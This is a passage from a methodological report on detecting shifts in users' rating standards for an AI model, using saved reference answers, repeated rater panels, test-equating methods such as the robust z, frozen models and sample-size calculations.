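| First half of the panel | Set A: 3.0 | Set B: 3.1 | +0.1 |
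| Second half of the panel | Set B: 3.3 | Set A: 2.8 | −0.5 |

The average change is −0.2, which is the change in the standard. The developer gets the same figure by comparing each set's earlier and later ratings, since A falls from 3.0 to 2.8 and B from 3.3 to 3.1. Different users rate the set each time, and none of them has seen it before. The method works only if the developer divides the panel at random and both sets respond equally to a change in standard.

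A third random group could rate set A in both rounds. If its rating of A falls by only 0.05 stars, seeing the same text again has hidden 0.15 of the 0.2-star fall. This group had as much practice as the others, so the difference must come from recognition, familiarity or both. Individual ratings can help separate the two. Recognition should make unusually many users give exactly the same number of stars as before, while familiarity should raise ratings across the group.

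If the panel alternates between only two sets of reference answers, users see the first set again in the third round. This doubles the time between viewings of the same text without making the panel meet less often.

Longer gaps between rounds would also weaken recognition, and probably familiarity, but they may reduce practice effects less. Rettig and Struminskaya cite a study in which practice effects could last 12 to 16 weeks. With longer gaps, the developer also learns about a change later. To test whether the gap is long enough, the developer can have a random part of the panel skip a round. If users who skipped April give the same ratings in July as users who took part in both rounds, the April round probably had little effect on the July ratings.

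### Asking what users recognise

After users rate an answer, the form can ask whether they have seen it before and, if so, whether they remember their earlier rating. As with the question about flaws, asking first could influence the new rating.

Some people will claim to recognise answers they have never seen, so the developer should also ask about a few new ones. Suppose 60% of users say they recognise a reference answer and 20% say they recognise a new one. Then about 50% truly recognise the reference answer, and 20% of the remaining half claim to by mistake, which adds the other 10%.

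Users who recognise an answer may still judge it afresh. As in the German study, the developer can compare how often users repeat their exact rating when they say they remember it and when they don't. This comparison is only a rough guide because users aren't randomly assigned to the two groups. Those with strong views may remember their ratings better and also have more stable standards. Dropping everyone who recognises an answer would therefore change who is in the panel. Comparing the groups randomly assigned to see an old or a new text gives a better estimate of how much repetition distorts the average rating.

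Asking users whether they remember their earlier answers can itself affect later rounds. Some of Rettig and Struminskaya's respondents had already answered this question twenty minutes after giving their original answers. Four months later, they were about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to claim that they remembered. A developer could limit this effect by asking a different small random group each round.

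Users' recollections also can't replace the ratings they actually gave. Rettig and Struminskaya cite another study in which people remembered their attitudes from more than ten years earlier as closer to their current beliefs than they had been. A user who has become stricter may likewise remember always being strict, so comparing her current rating with the one she remembers would show no change.

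## Which answers should serve as references, and how long do they stay valid?

A developer can subtract reference ratings from live ratings without the audit, because the subtraction needs only ratings of answers that stay the same, whether good or bad. The developer needs the audit to choose references of low, middle and high quality, to learn whether more lenient users are accepting real errors, and to notice when an answer that was correct in January is wrong by July.

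### What an audit records

Auditors can start by splitting an answer into separate claims and checking each one. They also note anything missing that a good answer would include. For every flaw, they record how someone else could confirm it. At least two experts then independently score the whole answer using a written rubric. Here is part of an invented record for an answer about savings.

| Entry | Finding | How to check it |
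|---|---|---|
| Claim: €5,000 at 6% interest becomes €5,300 after one year | Correct | Arithmetic |
| Claim: it becomes €5,600 after two years | Wrong, should be €5,618 | Arithmetic |
| Omission: tax on the interest | Serious for many savers | Judgement, guided by the rubric |
| Overall quality, 1 to 5 | 3, 3 and 4 from three auditors | Judgement, guided by the rubric |

School testing is a well-documented model for the rubric. TIMSS, an international study, has tested pupils in mathematics and science every four years since 1995. *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS* (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024) describes its scoring guides for questions that need human markers. The guides give examples of correct and incorrect answers, including the least complete answer that still earns credit. Some also include borderline answers that seem right but fall short. For the most complicated guides,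 trainers go through 8 to 12 scored examples, and markers then practise on another 8 to 12.

Tyack, Fishbein and colleagues (2025) report in *Reviewing the TIMSS Achievement Data* that two markers in the same country gave the same score to 94–97% of answers on average in the 2023 TIMSS tests. They considered deleting a question for a country if agreement there fell below 60%. Experts will probably agree less about a page of advice than about a pupil's answer worth one or two points, so a developer who kept only the answers with high agreement might end up with mostly factual ones.

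### When the auditors' standards move

Auditors use AI assistants too, and may become stricter or more lenient. This wouldn't affect the ratings of existing references, but it would affect the choice of new ones. If auditors had become stricter, an answer they now called "middling" would be better than one they called "middling" a year ago.

A blind re-audit can detect this. The developer mixes old reference answers with new ones, removes the dates and earlier scores, and asks experts to audit them all. TIMSS checks its markers in a similar way. In 2023, each country with digital tests from both 2019 and 2023 re-marked 200 answers from 2019 for each question in a set. On average, the old and new scores matched exactly in 88–96% of cases, depending on the subject and grade.

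Exact agreement doesn't show whether the changed scores rose or fell. Suppose auditors re-score 100 answers and 90 scores stay the same. If five of the others rise and five fall, the auditors are probably just inconsistent. If all ten fall, they have probably become stricter, since ten random changes would all go the same way only about once in 500 times.

Flaws that anyone can check are less exposed to this problem, although their seriousness is still a matter of judgement. The sum in the savings answer will always be wrong, and a program that fails a test will keep failing it if the auditors save the software versions used.

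### Covering what people ask for

When two tests share questions, test makers choose the shared ones to reflect the whole test's content and range of difficulty. Huynh and Meyer (2010), in *Use of Robust z in Detecting Unstable Items in Item Response Theory*, add that test makers usually avoid sharing very easy or very hard questions. In fourth-grade mathematics, 48% of the questions shared by the 2019 and 2023 TIMSS tests were about numbers, compared with 51% of all the 2023 questions. These percentages are calculated from counts in Fishbein, Yin and Bezirhan (2024), *TIMSS 2023 Achievement Scaling Implementation*.

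Poor coverage can hide a decline completely. Suppose 60% of live requests are factual questions and 40% ask for advice. Between January and July, the advice gets worse by half a star, but users get used to it and rate advice half a star more leniently. They rate factual answers as strictly as before.

| | Change in live quality | Change in live rating | Change in reference rating |
|---|---|---|---|
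| Factual questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Advice | −0.5 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| All requests, weighted by use | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 |

If all the references are factual, their ratings stay flat and the developer concludes that nothing has changed. If the references include both facts and advice, weighted by use, the subtraction gives the correct overall decline of 0.2 stars. Separate calculations for facts and advice also show where the decline happened.

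The references also need to cover different languages, levels of difficulty and levels of quality. Four kinds of task, five languages, three levels of difficulty and three levels of quality make 180 combinations, which is too many for anyone to rate in every round. TIMSS has the same problem and gives each pupil only two of its fourteen blocks of mathematics questions. A developer could spread the references across users in a similar way, or cover only the most common combinations and leave live ratings for the rest uncorrected.

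Translating one set of references into every language would be risky. Most of the few questions that TIMSS removed in 2023 had translation problems. Each language group can instead rate references drawn from its own live exchanges, which is enough to follow changes over time.

### What a saved answer leaves out

Rating saved answers differs from live use, even when the answers are well chosen. The rater has no personal stake in the result and doesn't know what came before the answer. For example, an assistant that remembers a user's nut allergy may give her an excellent recipe that looks ordinary to everyone else. A short note about the person who asked would help, but the rater would then be judging on that person's behalf.

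In a long conversation, a user who has already corrected the assistant three times may lose patience at the fourth mistake. A rater who sees only the last answer has no reason to be annoyed. Showing the whole conversation would restore the context, but the rater would have to read for many minutes to give a single rating.

The gap between live use and saved answers is widest for agents, which carry out tasks over minutes or hours. A user who leaves an agent to repair a program judges how often it interrupted her, what it cost and whether the repair still works a week later. A saved report of the work shows little of this. Users could become much stricter about agents without changing how they rate saved answers, so a developer shouldn't use saved answers to correct ratings of agent sessions without evidence that the two sets of ratings change together.

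### Fixed answers or a frozen model?

Instead of saving answers, a developer could keep an old model running and have users rate what it writes. This would hold the model constant rather than the text of the answers.

| Reference | What stays the same | What can still change, besides the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Saved prompts and answers | The task and every word of the answer | Whether the facts are still true, and how the answer looks beside newer ones |
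| Saved prompts, given again to a frozen model | The task and the model version | The wording of the answers, and the software and settings around the model |
| A frozen model with users' new prompts | The model version | The tasks, the answers, and the software and settings |

Chen and colleagues came closest to using saved prompts with a frozen model when they analysed 115,020 Arena votes on prompts that recurred often. "Both are bad" votes rose by 1.61 percentage points a month, similar to the rise in the whole log. But the standard error was 0.96, so the true figure could be from about zero to 3.5. The log also doesn't identify the individual prompts, and their mix may have changed.

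Giving a frozen model new prompts has a large advantage over using saved answers, because users write their own requests, care about the results and can hold long conversations. With users' consent, a developer could send a small random share of live requests to a frozen version and compare all three sets of ratings. The figures below are invented.

| | Change in average stars, January to July | Possible causes |
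|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | −0.2 | Stricter standard or closer scrutiny |
| Frozen model, new requests | −0.5 | The same, plus harder requests |
| Current assistant, new requests | −0.3 | The same, plus changes in the assistant |

The frozen model lost 0.3 stars more than the reference answers, which suggests that requests have become harder. The current assistant lost 0.2 stars less than the frozen model, so it has probably improved.

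That last comparison doesn't need the reference answers. The same population of users rates both models on requests of the same kind, so a shared change in standard cancels out. A frozen model in live use may therefore be the better reference if the only question is whether the assistant has changed. However, some users receive answers from an outdated model, the software around that model must not change, and harder requests may lower its ratings more than the current model's. A frozen model also can't separate a stricter standard from harder requests, so saved answers are needed for that.

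### How reference answers age

When a reference answer ages, users perceive its quality differently although the text hasn't changed, so vignette equivalence fails over time.

The simplest way a reference answer can become invalid is that the facts change. An answer that correctly names the newest version of a phone in January may be wrong by July. If its rating falls by half a star for that reason, subtracting that change from the change in live ratings makes the live answers look half a star better than they are. Avoiding questions about prices, office-holders and new products removes much of the risk. Showing the date of the exchange helps less, because users must then remember what was true at the time.

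Ageing in style and difficulty is harder to deal with, because it can look like the change in standard that the developer wants to measure. A reference's drop in rating reflects that change only if a live answer of the same quality would have lost as much. Suppose users tire of long bulleted lists, which the current assistant no longer produces. An old reference full of them loses stars but live answers do not, so using the reference's drop to correct live ratings would overcorrect them.

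A task can also become trivial. Users who were impressed by a working spreadsheet formula in January may take one for granted in July. They have become stricter about formulas, but perhaps not about the harder tasks they now bring to the assistant.

School tests have the same ambiguity. When pupils' results on a shared question change more than their results on the others, the question may have become unsuitable, or teachers may have started to teach that topic better. *Item Parameter Drift as an Indication of Differential Opportunity to Learn* (Sukin, 2010) points out that in the second case it is hard to decide whether to remove the question.

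### Screening the references for drift of their own

Test makers compare scores from different years through equating, which uses questions shared by two tests to put both on one scale. The shared questions are called anchor items or common items. He and Cui (2020) explain in *Evaluating Robust Scale Transformation Methods With Multiple Outlying Common Items* that these items can drift because pupils have seen them before or the curriculum has changed.

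A widely used check, the robust z, measures how far each item's change departs from that of a typical item:

z = (change in the item − median change) / (0.74 × interquartile range of the changes)

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the changes. Multiplied by 0.74, it approximates the standard deviation, but one extreme item can't distort it much. Huynh and Meyer describe how South Carolina used the check:

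1. Analysts estimate the difficulty of each common item separately for the two tests.
2. They keep every item if the two sets of difficulties have a correlation of at least 0.95 and the ratio of their standard deviations is between 0.9 and 1.1.
3. Otherwise they remove items one at a time, starting with the largest z, until both conditions hold or 20% of the items have gone.

Other users of the check flag every item with a z above 1.96 or below −1.96. The following example applies the calculation to invented ratings of seven reference answers.

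| Reference answer | January | July | Change | Robust z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.60 | 2.50 | −0.10 | 0.9 |
| B | 2.90 | 2.70 | −0.20 | 0.0 |
| C | 3.10 | 2.85 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| D | 3.30 | 3.15 | −0.15 | 0.5 |
| E | 3.50 | 2.70 | −0.80 | −5.4 |
| F | 3.80 | 3.50 | −0.30 | −0.9 |
| G | 4.00 | 3.80 | −0.20 | 0.0 |

The correlation between the January and July ratings is 0.88, so the South Carolina rule removes E. This raises the correlation to 0.99, and the rule removes nothing further. Without E, the reference ratings fell by an average of 0.20 stars instead of 0.29. If live ratings also fell by 0.20, the developer would now conclude that live quality had stayed the same rather than improved by 0.09.

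If E had been the only reference, the other six answers would all have seemed to gain at least half a star, and the developer would have had no way to notice the problem. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a methodological review, warns that a badly chosen anchor can hide shifts in some items and create apparent ones in others.

With star ratings, the check can wrongly flag references as aged. It treats an equal change in every item as normal, but a stretched scale or a ceiling can make good and poor references move by different amounts. Screening can also remove too many items. *Finding Stability* (Steedle, 2022) compared five screening methods by equating versions of the ACT, an American college-entrance test, to themselves, so that any difference in scores was an error. For one version of the English test, the robust z removed an average of 2.9 of 19 common items, and the typical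 error was 0.38 points. A method that removed 7.3 had an error of 0.46. ACT's own method removed 0.4 and had the smallest error, 0.35, but ACT also ran the study.

A flag is therefore better treated as a reason to recheck an answer. Tyack and colleagues required several kinds of evidence before deleting a question. When developers recheck a reference answer, they might find a fact that is out of date. If they find no problem, they can report the result with and without that answer.

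### How stable are items in practice?

In *MAP Growth Item Parameter Drift Study* (He, 2022), the American testing organisation NWEA re-estimated the difficulty of 9,800 questions from MAP Growth, its computer-based school test. NWEA had set the original difficulties before May 2013. The new estimates came from tests that pupils took between autumn 2017 and spring 2019, at least four years later.

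The robust z flagged between 4.2% and 6.9% of the questions, depending on the subject. A cut-off of 1.96 would flag about 5% if the changes in difficulty followed a bell curve, so there were few outliers. When the study rescored samples of old tests with the new difficulties, average scores moved by at most 0.3 points on a scale that NWEA reports in whole points. Individual scores moved by up to 5 points, because some pupils had seen more of the changed questions than others.

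School questions can thus last for years, and a study cited in the same report found that some test scales may stay stable for about fifteen years. Assistant answers will probably age faster because the products around them change within months, but nobody appears to have measured how fast. The robust z can't show this by itself, because if all seven references had aged by 0.2 stars, the median would have fallen by the same amount and no answer would have stood out.

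### Replacing references through an overlap

TIMSS follows a rule, often credited to the statisticians Albert Beaton and John Tukey, that tracking change requires keeping the measuring instrument the same. But its questions must also reflect current lessons and everyday life, as Aldrich, Bookbinder and Khorramdel (2024) explain in *Developing the TIMSS Mathematics and Science Achievement Instruments*. TIMSS therefore replaces only part of each test. IEA, which runs TIMSS, says that about two-thirds of the questions usually carry over, and that a question typically appears in three tests in a row. The tests are four years apart, so eight years pass between such a question's first use and its last.

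In 2023, eight of the fourteen blocks in each subject came from the 2019 test and six were new. For fourth-grade mathematics, the analysts treated 84 questions as common to both years, 87 as specific to 2019 and 99 as specific to 2023. They analysed both years' answers together, which let them use the common questions to place the new ones on the existing scale.

Reference answers could overlap in the same way. Suppose the developer adds a new answer, H, in July, and it averages 3.3 stars. The older references show that users have become 0.2 stars stricter since January, so H would have received about 3.5 stars then. If the shift was the same for all answers, H can replace an older reference in October. H should cover the same kind of task as the reference it replaces, or coverage will get slightly worse with every replacement.

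The overlap can also reveal ageing that affects all the old answers. Auditors judge the answers without knowing their dates, and first-time panel members then rate old and new answers that the auditors judged equally good. If they consistently give the old answers fewer stars, those answers have probably aged in a way the audit missed. Returning members are less suitable because they have seen only the old answers before.

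Each replacement adds a link to a chain, and Fishbein and colleagues connect the 2023 results to 1995 through such a chain. If each link has an independent random error of 0.05 stars, the error after nine links is 0.15 stars, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Errors from ageing add up instead, because they all favour the assistant. If the old references lose 0.03 stars at every link, the error after nine links is 0.27 stars.

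### Tuning the assistant to the references

When reference ratings fall, subtracting the change makes the assistant look better. This gives a developer who wants favorable results a reason to keep references that become outdated and retire those that stay valid. The rules for choosing and retiring references should be set before the ratings come in, ideally by people who aren't responsible for the release.

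Harm is possible even without such a motive. Suppose engineers study the references and train the assistant on similar tasks, which make up half of live use. Its answers to those tasks improve by 0.4 stars, and users come to expect this and rate such answers 0.4 stars more strictly. Nothing changes in the other half, so live ratings stay flat overall while reference ratings fall by 0.4. Subtracting the reference change from the live change then gives a gain of 0.4 stars, when the true average gain is 0.2.

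TIMSS keeps the questions it plans to reuse confidential and requires its reviewers and national staff to sign agreements. A developer can likewise keep the references out of training data and away from the people who train the model. The references still won't be completely secret, because panel members see them and may post them online, where they could enter a later model's training data. Replacing the references regularly limits the damage. The developer can also show some references to only a few users and check whether the ratings of those references change in the same way as the ratings of the main set.

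## How would a working panel be set up and read?

Nobody appears to have run a panel of this kind, so the protocol below is a proposal, and its numbers are only reasonable starting points.

| Part of the panel | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Members | A random 2,400 of the assistant's active users, plus a few hundred first-time raters each quarter |
| Timing | Each member rates every three months, and a random third of the panel rates each month |
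| Reference answers | Three per session, of low, middle and high audited quality, from a pool that covers the main kinds of task |
| Live answers | Three of the member's own exchanges from the past week, chosen at random |
| Presentation | All six in random order, with no model name, date or audit score |
| Rating | The same stars as in ordinary use |
| Forced choice | Another pair of reference answers, side by side, after the ratings |

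In ordinary use, people choose which answers to rate, and they may mostly rate those that delight or annoy them. Selecting live exchanges at random removes that bias. Panel members rate the live answers and the fixed reference answers in the same session, so a bad mood or a change to the rating form is likely to affect both.

For the final pair, members choose the better answer and then say whether each one is good enough to use, as Chen and colleagues suggested for Arena. The pair comes last and uses answers members haven't just rated, so that the comparison and the individual ratings don't influence each other.

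### Who rates, and how often

The panel needs returning members because a change of raters can hide a change in the product. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants. Three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of its interviews between March and August 2026. Average scores hardly moved, but a reviewer who joined in May scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than his colleague. After adjusting for this difference, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent's reliability had risen by 0.53 standard deviations.

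The adjustment was possible because one reviewer had scored every batch. But if both reviewers had become stricter or more lenient together, the shift in scores would have looked like a change in the agent. Rescoring a few fixed recordings with each batch could have revealed such a shift.

Members need time between sessions to forget their ratings. Three months is probably enough, judging by the German memory study, but an assistant can change much faster. Zhang and Esposito estimated that, about five weeks after an evaluation, the uncertainty about their agent's reliability was as large as the biggest change they had seen around a software release. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden jumps. If a third of the panel rates each month, the developer gets monthly results while each member still rates only every three months, although the results for neighbouring months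 come from different people.

Zhang and Esposito's model also gives a rule for the best interval between evaluations, provided that each one is precise:

interval = √(2c / (κq))

Here c is the cost of one evaluation, κ measures the loss from acting on a wrong estimate, and q is how fast reliability drifts, in variance per week. The developer should run evaluations half as often if each one costs four times as much, and twice as often if q is four times as large. The same reasoning could apply to users' standards, but a developer would first need a year or so of panel data to estimate how fast those standards drift.

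### What should members know?

Zhang and colleagues didn't tell the 63 researchers in the repeated-idea study that one idea would return, though the researchers had agreed to take part and a university ethics board had approved the study. A developer could be more open by telling panel members that they will see saved answers, that some contain mistakes and that some may reappear, without saying which.

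Telling members to expect mistakes and repeats may change how they rate. Those who expect mistakes may read more closely than they do at work, and those who expect repeats may try to remember their old ratings. If the notice is the same in every round and its effect stays constant, the effect cancels out when the developer compares rounds. To check whether the effect is constant, the developer could mention repeats to only a random half of new members and compare how the two halves' ratings change between rounds.

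The developer could instead mix reference answers into normal use without telling anyone, so that the assistant sometimes returned a saved answer to a common question. The user would have a real interest in the answer and no reason to treat it as a test, which would make response consistency much more plausible. But someone who never agreed to take part might act on an answer that the developer knew was wrong. Using only good answers would avoid most of that harm, but they wouldn't cover the lower part of the scale. Few people would ask the same question again months later, so the developer would also lose the ability to compare each person's ratings over time.

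Even willing members may end up believing a false claim in a reference answer, so the developer should leave out dangerous errors, such as wrong medicine doses. It should explain the other errors when it retires the answer, because explaining them sooner would teach members what to look for.

### How many members?

The number of members depends on how much individual ratings vary and how small a shift the developer wants to detect. Zhang and colleagues put the random error in a single rating at 1.585 points on their 0–10 scale. A change contains the error of two ratings, so its standard deviation is 1.585 × √2, or about 2.24 points. The number of returning members needed is

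n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2.24 / shift)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives the panel 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of the chosen size.

| Shift on the 0–10 scale | Same shift in stars | Returning members, one reference each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.32 | 63 |
| 0.44 | 0.18 | 200 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 1,000 |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 3,900 |

As the first row shows, the smallest shift the study could reliably detect with 63 participants was nearly twice the 0.44 points it observed. Detecting a shift half as large requires four times as many panel members.

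The corrected change in live ratings is also noisy. The same study's published interval implies that individual corrected changes had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. Detecting a corrected gain of 0.29 points, the size of the raw gain, would have taken about 550 participants.

Having each member rate more reference answers reduces only the noise that differs from answer to answer. If a member is in a generous mood, all of her ratings rise, and averaging them doesn't remove the increase. The next table shows how many members the panel needs to detect a shift of 0.2 points, depending on how much of the variation in individual changes is shared across a member's ratings.

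| Share of variation common to a member's ratings | One reference | Three references | Six references |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 990 | 330 | 160 |
| A quarter | 990 | 490 | 370 |
| Half | 990 | 660 | 580 |

The true share for assistant answers is unknown. Results from Zhang and colleagues' smaller group hint that extra items help. Its 24 members each re-rated seven ideas, and the average change had a standard error of about 0.19 points, compared with 0.28 for the 63 people who each re-rated one. The 0.19 is too low if the calculation treated each person's seven ratings as independent.

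Rating extra answers also tires people. Zhang and colleagues repeated only one idea because their survey already took 20 to 30 minutes, with nine scores for each of seven ideas. Eight texts with far fewer questions should take less time. Going from three references to six would reduce the number of members needed by relatively few if much of the variation is shared.

If a quarter of the variation is shared, each monthly group needs about 490 returning members. A group that starts with 800 members and loses 10% at each of four later rounds still has about 525 after a year, so the proposed panel starts with 2,400 members in three monthly groups. Detecting a 0.2-point difference between programmers and other users would take about twice as many returning members of each type.

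Some noise doesn't shrink as the panel grows. News about a rival product, for example, might make everyone stricter for a week. If such events typically move the average by 0.1 stars, a comparison of two single weeks has a standard error of at least 0.14 stars, even with a million members. Spreading each round over four weeks halves that minimum if the events in different weeks are unrelated.

### When dissatisfied members leave

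Dropout can make users seem more satisfied than they are. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) describes four rounds of interviews about AI in museums, during which the panel shrank from 23 people to 19. One person who left had strongly resisted AI, and resistance seemed to soften in later rounds. Some people may have changed their minds, but the group would have seemed less resistant after that person left even if no one had.

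Comparing each member only with themselves avoids part of the problem, because people who leave no longer count in either round. But it still understates the shift if people leave because their standards have risen. Suppose 300 of 1,000 members become one star stricter and the rest don't change, so the average change is −0.30 stars. If 200 of the stricter members give up on the assistant and leave the panel, the average change among the remaining 800 is only −0.13.

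The subtraction can still give the right change in live quality for those 800, since they supplied both sets of ratings. But the developer would underestimate how much users' standards had risen, and would miss that these higher standards were driving people away.

The developer can pay members to keep rating reference answers after they stop using the assistant. For those who leave anyway, it can calculate a range for the average change, from −0.10 stars if the 200 missing members had not changed to −0.30 if all had become one star stricter. Sprangers and colleagues recommend testing results against different assumptions about missing answers, because people may drop out for reasons connected to the shift. They add that researchers haven't agreed on the best way to handle missing answers.

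### Reading the results

Before each round, the developer should decide how small a change in ratings counts as flat. Suppose it chooses 0.1 stars in either direction. With 1,000 members, one reference each and a standard deviation of 0.9 stars, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.06 stars either side of the estimate, so it can fit inside that margin. With 200 members it extends 0.12 stars, so the panel could never establish that ratings were flat. If the interval includes values both inside and outside the margin, the result is undecided and doesn't belong in the table below.

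| References | Live answers | Likeliest reading | Main rival | Check that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Users are more lenient, and answers are about as good as before | Answers improved, and familiarity raised the reference ratings | Ratings of the references by first-time raters |
| Up | Flat | Answers got worse, and leniency hid it | Familiarity raised only the reference ratings | Ratings of the references by first-time raters |
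| Up | Down | Answers got worse by more than the live ratings show | Requests became harder | A frozen model's ratings on new requests |
| Flat | Up | Answers improved | Users became more lenient but repeated their old reference ratings | Ratings by members who see a matched set for the first time |
| Flat | Flat | Little changed | Opposite changes cancelled out | Separate results for each kind of user and task |
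| Flat | Down | Answers got worse | Requests became harder | A frozen model's ratings on new requests |
| Down | Up | Answers improved by more than the live ratings show | The references have aged | A blind re-audit beside new answers |
| Down | Flat | Answers improved just enough to satisfy stricter users | Practice lowered only the reference ratings | Ratings of the references by first-time raters |
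| Down | Down | Users are stricter, and answers are about as good as before | Users notice more errors, which costs live answers more | Paired versions with and without an error |

When ratings of the reference and live answers move in the same direction, a shift in how users rate can explain the whole change only if both move by about the same amount. If the reference ratings fall by 0.1 stars and the live ratings by 0.5, the live answers have probably got worse too.

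Arena's history resembles the row with falling references and flat live ratings, because better models roughly made up for harsher voters.

A result is useful only if it can change what the developer does. In Zhang and Esposito's model, an evaluation has no value when the repair schedule is already fixed. The developer should therefore write down in advance what it would do for each possible result, such as holding back a release if ratings of the reference answers rise while live ratings stay flat.

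### Should the developer remove the drift?

Subtracting the change in the reference ratings from the live ratings shows how good live answers are by January's standard. Whether that is the right figure to use depends on the decision and on why the standard moved. Users may have become stricter about unsupported claims because they learned to recognise them, or because they now do work in which such claims cause real damage. They may have become more lenient because they found that the claims rarely matter, or because they got used to them. The ratings don't distinguish between these causes.

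Health researchers face the same choice when patients change how they judge their own health. Sawatzky, Kwon and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Implications of response shift for micro-, meso-, and macro-level healthcare decision-making* that whether to use adjusted or unadjusted scores depends on the decision and on who it affects.

One argument for adjusting scores is that a good product can teach people to judge it more harshly. Sawatzky and colleagues describe a course that helped people manage a chronic illness. About 87% of participants changed their standard on at least one question, and some realised their health before the course had been worse than they had thought. Unadjusted scores would understate the benefit, and managers might cancel the course. Similarly, if an assistant starts linking its sources, users may learn to check them, and its ratings could fall even though its answers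 had improved.

Adjusting also guards against habituation. *Influence of response shift and disposition on patient-reported outcomes* gives the example of a patient who gets used to severe fatigue during chemotherapy and reports less of it than expected. Sawatzky and colleagues point out that if patients no longer feel a condition as a burden, curing it appears to add little to their quality of life, and a health service may decide that the treatment isn't worth its cost. Guidelines in many countries favour asking the general public how bad a condition is, because the public pays most of the taxes and insurance premiums that fund care. This also limits the effect of habituation, since most of the people asked have never had the condition. Auditors could play a similar role for an assistant by counting invented quotations as errors even if users stop minding them.

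The argument against adjusting ratings is that the new standard may be the right one. In rehabilitation, or when an illness has no cure, treatment can aim to help patients judge their lives differently, so adjusting for the shift would remove that benefit from the results. An assistant's users may change their standards because their needs have changed. A lawyer who used an assistant for letters in January and uses it for contracts in July gains nothing from knowing that its answers would have satisfied her in January. Outside judges can also be wrong about what matters. The public usually rates an illness as worse than patients with it do, and auditors may penalise flaws that make no difference to users.

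A developer can report both figures, as Chen and colleagues propose, instead of choosing one for every purpose. In the earlier worked example, live answers averaged 3.9 stars in both January and July by users' current standard. By January's standard, they fell from 3.9 to between 3.5 and 3.7, depending on the references. The January figure is the better guide to whether a release made the answers worse, and the current figure is the better guide to whether users will stay. For training data, the choice depends on whether the developer wants the model to follow users' changing wishes or meet a fixed target.

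Neither figure shows why the standard changed. Sprangers and colleagues suggest interviewing some respondents, showing them their earlier ratings and asking open questions about the difference. The developer could also ask a random part of the panel to score accuracy, clarity and tone separately, then check whether accuracy counts for more in the overall rating than before. Zhang and colleagues did this with eight qualities of research ideas and found no significant change between rounds in how much each quality counted, although their study covered only a few weeks.

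### What other measures cost and miss

A panel is expensive, and some questions have cheaper answers.

| Measure | Main cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Reference panel | Audits, payments to members and months of waiting | Whether users judge saved answers as they judge their own |
| Relative verdicts on old and new models | Running the old model, and users' time to read two answers | Whether either answer is good enough |
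| Retrospective re-rating | One more question | Faulty or biased memory |
| Task outcomes | Linking each answer to what happened next | Answers whose results nobody records |

If the developer only wants to know whether a new model is better than the last one, relative verdicts are probably the best choice. Users see both models' answers to the same request, so a change in users' standards or a shift to harder requests can't by itself make one model look better.

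Health researchers call retrospective re-rating the then-test. After treatment, patients rate their current health and re-rate their health before treatment. Suppose a user's live ratings average 3.9 stars in both January and July, but in July she re-rates January's answers at an average of 4.3. By her July standard, the answers have got worse by 0.4 stars. The difference between her two ratings of January's answers suggests she has become more lenient by the same amount.

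The calculation works only if she remembers January accurately. Sébille and colleagues warn that people may also adjust their recollections to please the researcher or to justify their own effort. A user who has just paid for an upgrade might remember the old version as worse than it was. Unlike a patient's past health, an old answer can be shown again, so the user's own exchange can serve as a personal reference answer. She may still rate it lower than she did in January because she has since learned that its advice failed.

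Task outcomes can be measured without ratings. Zhang and Esposito compared applicants' support tickets about the interviewing agent with their tickets about technical problems, filed through the same system. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to the others, consistent with the rise in the adjusted scores. But applicants could also have become less willing to complain. The mix of applicants was changing at the time, with referrals falling from 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April to 44% for those posted in August.

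An assistant's developer can count how often code passes its tests or how often a user asks the same question again. Most advice leaves no such record, and a user who loses money by following bad savings advice may never connect the loss to the assistant.
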